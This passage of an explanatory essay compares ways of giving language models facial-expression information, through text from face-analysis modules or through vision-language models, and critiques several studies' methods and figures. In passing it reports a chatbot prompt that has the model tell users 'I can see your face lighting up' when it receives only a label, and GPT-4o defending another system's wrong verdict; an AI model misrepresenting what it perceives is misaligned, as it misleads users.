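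The face module labelled people's expressions "disgust" or "anger" in 25 of the 40 conversations. When people said they had felt attentive, it chose "disgust" 62.5 per cent of the time. Dragut and colleagues attribute this to a "poker face" effect, in which people look serious while they concentrate on talking to a machine. But they compared the module's labels only with the feelings people reported. No observers labelled the faces, so we can't tell how often the module got an expression wrong and how often the expression didn't match the feeling.

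If someone used the word "scared" while telling an old story, GPT-4 tended to conclude that the person was in a negative state now. It may also have had an unfair advantage, because it wrote the robot's side of the conversations and its instructions named the emotion to evoke, which was happiness in 22 of the 40. If those instructions were still in the prompt when it analysed the user's replies, it could have used them to guess the answer.

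### From the camera to the prompt

Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Prompting*, built a complete pipeline of this kind for a chatbot that uses DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model. It works in five steps:

1. A camera films the user, who types in an ordinary chat window.
2. Software finds the face in each frame. If it picks out someone in the background instead, every later step describes the wrong person.
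3. FaceReader 9.1, an earlier version of the commercial program in the robustness study, estimates the strength of each basic emotion, along with valence and arousal.
4. Once a second, another program keeps only the strongest emotion and the latest valence and arousal. When the user sends a message, the server takes the last three seconds of these readings, selects the most frequent emotion and averages the valence and arousal that go with it. It adds the result to the prompt as text, for example sadness with an intensity of 0.62, a valence of −0.3 and an arousal of 0.7.
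5. DeepSeek-R1 receives this text with the user's message and writes a reply. Its instructions tell it to use a calm, reassuring tone when valence is low and shorter sentences when arousal is high.

*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) gives a general formula for the last step:

y = LLM(P(q, O))

Here q is the user's question, O is the text from the perception module, P is the template that combines them and y is the answer. The image isn't in the formula, so the language model can't go back to it.

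Step 4 removes a lot of information. Suppose the three readings are happiness with a valence of 0.6, happiness with 0.5, and sadness with −0.4. The prompt will report happiness with a valence of 0.55 and won't show that the user looked sad for a second. Stacchio and colleagues average the readings because estimates from single frames fluctuate when the head moves, but averaging can't distinguish a false reading from a brief expression.

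### Three descriptions of one face

The choice of output matters as much as the quality of the module. Suppose the woman at the retirement party is still smiling slightly as the photographer lowers the camera, but her eyebrows have drawn together and she is looking at the door. The table shows three outputs a module could produce for this moment. The numbers are invented, and the intensities run from 0 to 5.

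| Type of output | What the language model receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | Happiness | The eyebrows, the gaze, the weakness of the smile and any doubt about the label |
| Action units | Lip corners raised 2.0 (confidence 0.95); eyebrows lowered 1.5 (0.60); cheeks raised 0.3 (0.80) | The gaze, the head position, any tears and anything else not on the list |
| Sentence | "She is smiling slightly, but her eyebrows are drawn together and she is looking at the door." | Exact intensities, confidence and whatever the writer left out |

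A language model that receives only the label will probably congratulate her. With the action units, it could detect the mixed signals, and the confidence of 0.60 is a reason to ask her rather than assume. Only the sentence mentions the door, which might be the most useful detail if she is waiting for someone. A sentence can also add something that isn't on the face. If the module had written "she looks worried", the language model couldn't separate the observation from the interpretation.

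The module could easily miss the eyebrows. The best system Zheng and colleagues tested had an average F1 score of 53 out of 100 over 12 action units, with 67 for lowered eyebrows and 45 for raised inner ones. If the module missed the eyebrows, the list would describe a plain smile, and so would the sentence if the module wrote it from the list. The language model would then give a confident answer based on a false report.

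Errors also add up along the chain. Suppose the software finds the right face 98 per cent of the time. When it does, the module gets the important movements right 70 per cent of the time, the text reports them correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the language model interprets a correct report properly 90 per cent of the time. All four steps succeed in

0.98 × 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.61

or 61 per cent of cases. A perfect language model would raise this only to 68 per cent, whereas a perfect estimate of the movements would raise it to 87.

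### Errors in the words and numbers

Converting measurements to text can introduce errors. *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion* (2026) uses a fixed description for each of 17 action units. It describes action unit 5 as raising the upper lip and exposing more of the teeth and gums, but action unit 5 actually raises the upper eyelid. A language model that relied on this text would be told that a person had bared their teeth whenever their eyes had widened.

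The descriptions can also be too specific. The one for raised outer eyebrows mentions how the wrinkles differ between the right and left sides. Presumably it describes one example face, but the system uses it for everyone.

Even an accurate description may not let a reader recover the original measurements. *A Novel FACS-Aligned Anatomical Text Description Paradigm for Fine-Grained Facial Behavior Synthesis* (2026) trained a classifier to identify action units from written descriptions of them, and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.731. Some of the errors may come from the classifier and some from vague wording in the descriptions.

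*Beyond Vision* (Mehra, Laban and Gunes, 2025) tested a much shorter description. A program called FaceChannel estimated valence and arousal for 700 photographs of Indian people, 100 for each of seven expressions. GPT-4o-mini received only these two numbers for each photograph and chose an expression. It was right 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing. It correctly labelled 98 of the sad faces and 87 of the happy ones, but it labelled all 100 disgusted faces sad and 93 of the surprised faces happy.

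Two numbers are too few for this task, since anger and fear are both unpleasant and agitated. The numbers also seem to have been inaccurate. GPT-4o-mini called 39 angry faces happy, which suggests that FaceChannel had rated many of them as pleasant. FaceChannel's own expression labels were right only 31.4 per cent of the time, and it called every angry face sad.

A second experiment helps separate the two problems. Mehra and colleagues used 3,047 photographs that people had labelled with one or more of 26 emotions. Even with valence and arousal ratings from people, GPT-4o-mini chose exactly the right set of emotions for only 18.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 11.0 per cent when it received FaceChannel's estimates.

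Mehra and colleagues are more optimistic about free descriptions, which they say align closely with human ones, but their evidence is weak. It depends on software that measures how similar two texts are, and one of their three measures put the similarity below their own threshold for chance. Another gave 84 per cent to a pair in which the human text described hostile disapproval and GPT-4o-mini's described anxiety, which would call for very different replies.

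### Connecting an image encoder instead

A developer can avoid the written description by connecting an image encoder to the language model through a projector. The language model then receives visual tokens, and the combined system is called a VLM. *Describe Your Facial Expressions by Linking Image Encoders and Large Language Models* did this with OPT, a language model that originally accepted only text.

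Visual tokens can carry far more information than an emotion label. A choice among seven emotions conveys at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, while each of Gemma 3's 256 visual tokens consists of thousands of numbers. The model can use the same tokens to answer a question about the woman's eyebrows and another about the door.

The data-processing inequality applies to visual tokens as it does to a text description. If two pictures produce the same internal representation, later reasoning cannot tell them apart, just as no model can tell apart two people who both typed "I'm fine". Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a serious problem for VLMs, which they believe tend to keep what is easy to put into words and lose fine spatial detail. On their test of visual tasks that are hard to describe, asking models to reason step by step or giving them examples often helped very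 little.

That fits the earlier finding that models use the direction of the head when they should use the eyes. But we can't tell from this argument how much a VLM loses from a particular face, because the inequality sets a limit but doesn't show how close any system comes to it. A VLM also has the practical advantage that nobody has to decide in advance which details to report.

General captioning software is a poor substitute for a module designed for faces. In the same paper that connected OPT to an encoder, the original BLIP-2 scored 0.031 on a measure of how closely its captions matched reference descriptions of facial movements. A version trained on such descriptions scored 0.263. Part of the gap is due to style, because the trained version had learned to write like the references. But a caption such as "a woman at a party" would give the language model almost no information about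 her face.

### The same picture as an image and as text

*Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* (Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a written description loses when one model does every step. GPT-4 Turbo rated 730 pictures for valence and arousal on scales from 0 to 100. GPT-4 also described each picture when asked "What's in this image?", and GPT-4 Turbo then rated the description without the picture.

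The model's ratings from the images correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for valence and 0.72 for arousal. Its ratings from the descriptions correlated at 0.79 and 0.65. So the text kept most of the information needed for these ratings, but the loss was very uneven. The table shows the average difference, in points, between the model's valence ratings and the human ones.

| Pictures | Rated from the image | Rated from the description |
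|---|---|---|
| Human rights violations | 11.0 | 19.8 |
| Mistreated animals | 9.5 | 15.1 |
| Neutral, mostly objects | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Snakes | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Spiders | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Babies, young animals and landscapes | 13.9 | 9.2 |
| All | 10.5 | 11.8 |

For snakes and spiders, the description worked as well as the image, probably because the word "spider" conveys most of what upsets people about the picture. Descriptions lost the most for pictures of people suffering. People rated the valence of these pictures at 28 on average, while the model rated it at 35 from the image and 46 from the description. A bland description evidently made the scene seem milder. But for positive pictures, the descriptions brought the model's ratings closer to the human ones.

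This is only indirect evidence about faces. Alrasheed and colleagues describe the pictures as non-facial, although the collection includes babies and people in distress. The ratings also concern how a picture affects the viewer, which can differ from what someone in it appears to feel. The question used to produce the descriptions didn't mention emotion, so a request to describe the people's expressions might have preserved more emotional information.

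### Did DeepSeek-V2.5 receive the faces?

One recent study appears to show a text-only model reading faces very badly. *Lightweight audio-visual sentiment analysis with dynamic mouth-state modeling and multimodal LLM benchmarking* (Yakaew, Racharak and colleagues, 2026) reports how well nine models classified 2,439 face images as positive, neutral or negative. The images came from RAVDESS, a set of studio recordings of actors speaking. Eight models scored between 56.0 and 70.8 per cent, while DeepSeek-V2.5, the text-only model, scored 12.1 per cent, or 16.3 per cent with a more random setting.

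The researchers ran DeepSeek-V2.5 from Ollama's library of downloadable models. Ollama's page describes this version as a merger of a chat model and a coding model, and lists no image component. Dataconomy states that the model accepts only text, and Hugging Face lists one of the two merged models under text generation. None of these is a detailed technical source, but they all suggest that the model cannot process images.

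Yakaew and colleagues also tested the models on spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound, and on a face together with three spectrograms. Some prompts included three labelled examples. The table compares DeepSeek-V2.5's accuracy with that of a program that always gives the same answer. The program's accuracy is calculated from the number of images with each label.

| Input | Always "positive", % | Always "neutral", % | Always "negative", % | DeepSeek-V2.5, % |
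|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 22.1 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 12.1 |
| Face, with examples | 22.1 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Spectrogram | 22.9 | 33.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Spectrogram, with examples | 22.9 | 33.2 | 43.9 | 33.2 |
| Face and spectrograms | 22.1 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 33.0 |

In four of the five tests, DeepSeek-V2.5's accuracy is exactly what it would get by giving the same answer every time, and its published F1 scores match too. In the remaining test, it scored lower than it would have by always giving any one of the three labels. A model that ignored the picture but always gave a valid label should get at least about 22 per cent, so many of DeepSeek's replies in that test probably contained no valid label.

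The scores and descriptions of DeepSeek-V2.5 together make it very likely that the model never received the faces as images. Constant answers alone wouldn't prove this. On the combined test, both versions of Qwen2.5-VL also scored exactly 33.0 per cent, and three other models that accept images matched the score of one of the constant answers, yet those models clearly did receive the images of faces alone.

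The prompts supplied the pictures in Base64, which represents a file as a long string of letters, digits and symbols. The software may have dropped this string or passed it to the model as ordinary text. If the string was passed on, the model received the whole picture, but in a form it almost certainly couldn't interpret. Either way, the 12.1 per cent doesn't measure how well DeepSeek-V2.5 reads faces.

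The study adds to the confusion by labelling Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.2 "text-based". Gemma 3 has an image encoder and got the highest score on faces, 70.8 per cent. Mistral's scores of 65.6 and 69.5 per cent would also be hard to explain if it had received no pictures.

The combined test also doesn't support Yakaew and colleagues' conclusion that current models have difficulty using faces and voices together. Six of the seven models tested this way each seem to have given the same answer every time, although five of those six had scored well above chance on the same faces alone. The unfamiliar spectrograms or the way the software sent four pictures at once may have caused the failure. A fairer test would give the models the actual sound or a transcript, which the researchers plan to do.

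### Choosing between a module and a VLM

No published study has given the same faces to a strong VLM and to a text-only model with a good face module, so we can only compare their accuracy indirectly. A conventional classifier is more accurate than a general-purpose VLM at assigning standard labels to photographs similar to the classifier's training data, and a text-only model can repeat the classifier's label. This advantage can disappear with other material. FaceReader, the program in Stacchio and colleagues' pipeline, did far better on posed stills than on actors who were speaking.

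Yakaew and colleagues' small network shows the same weakness. Using faces and voices, it correctly classified 84.9 per cent of RAVDESS clips of actors it hadn't trained on, but 60 per cent of 20 webcam videos, and it missed all five positive ones. With faces alone, it scored 63.0 per cent, below Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't trained on RAVDESS.

A perception module that can answer follow-up questions should handle unanticipated questions better than one that sends a fixed report. In *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the app of the same name, a small VLM describes an image to DeepSeek-R1, which can query it for more detail. DeepSeek-R1's score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, rose from 54.8 per cent without the images to 67.4 per cent with the VLM, close to GPT-4o's 68.3. In *SeeingEye* (2025), one model similarly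 refines a structured description for another over repeated rounds.

These results may not carry over to faces. The questions in MMMU depend heavily on knowledge, and DeepSeek-R1 could answer more than half of them without any image. Follow-up questions also added little. With GPT-4 as the reasoner, the score was 64.6 per cent with several rounds of conversation and 64.0 per cent with one. Huang and colleagues also removed training examples for which the conversations never reached the right answer, typically because the visual information was too complex or abstract to convey in text. A slight tension around the eyes could well be just as hard to convey.

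The delay before a reply depends mostly on the language model. Yakaew and colleagues' network took 34.4 milliseconds to process ten frames on a fast laptop, not counting face detection or preparing the audio. In Stacchio and colleagues' tests, replies took an average of 1.6 seconds with a small Llama model and 23.3 seconds with DeepSeek-R1, which generates lengthy reasoning before it answers. A face module can run while the user is still typing, so it need not delay the reply much. A system in which two models exchange messages about the picture will be slower, because each round requires more text.

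A perception module can offer more privacy because the video never has to leave the user's computer. Stacchio and colleagues' system sends only the emotion, its intensity, valence, arousal and the time to a server, which runs the language model locally. A developer could also send these data to a remote language model without uploading anyone's face. But a record that someone looked sad at 10:42 is sensitive too, and the system stores one with every message. A VLM such as Gemma 3 can also run locally, so privacy depends more on where the processing happens than on whether the developer uses a module or a VLM.

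The clearest advantage of a module is that people can check what it passed to the language model, whereas they can't read visual tokens this way. If a reply seems odd, a developer can find the line about the face in the log, change "sadness" to "happiness" and rerun the prompt to see whether the label affected the answer. To find out whether the label was right, someone also has to compare it with the video.

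Users may not realise how little information the language model receives. Stacchio and colleagues' instructions to DeepSeek-R1 include the sample reply "I can see your face lighting up as well!", although the model gets only a label and a few numbers. The researchers also instruct it to gently mention any mismatch between the user's words and face. If the module mistakes concentration for anger, as the module in the robot study may have done, the chatbot could ask a contented person what is upsetting them.

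It is also unclear whether the facial data improved the conversations. Only five people tried the system, all from the researchers' laboratory, and none used a version without the facial data. A stronger test would compare versions with the correct labels, no labels, and another user's labels. If people rated all three equally, that would suggest the face module did not improve the conversations.

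A tested module is the better choice for a narrow task that needs a record, such as logging how often a person smiles during a session. A VLM is usually more suitable for open questions about a photograph because it can use details that no one thought to measure. A developer can also give a VLM both the picture and the module's measurements, but should check how it handles conflicts between them. When GPT-4o's prompt included another system's wrong verdict about two faces, the model usually defended that verdict, so it may also rely on a mistaken measurement over the picture.
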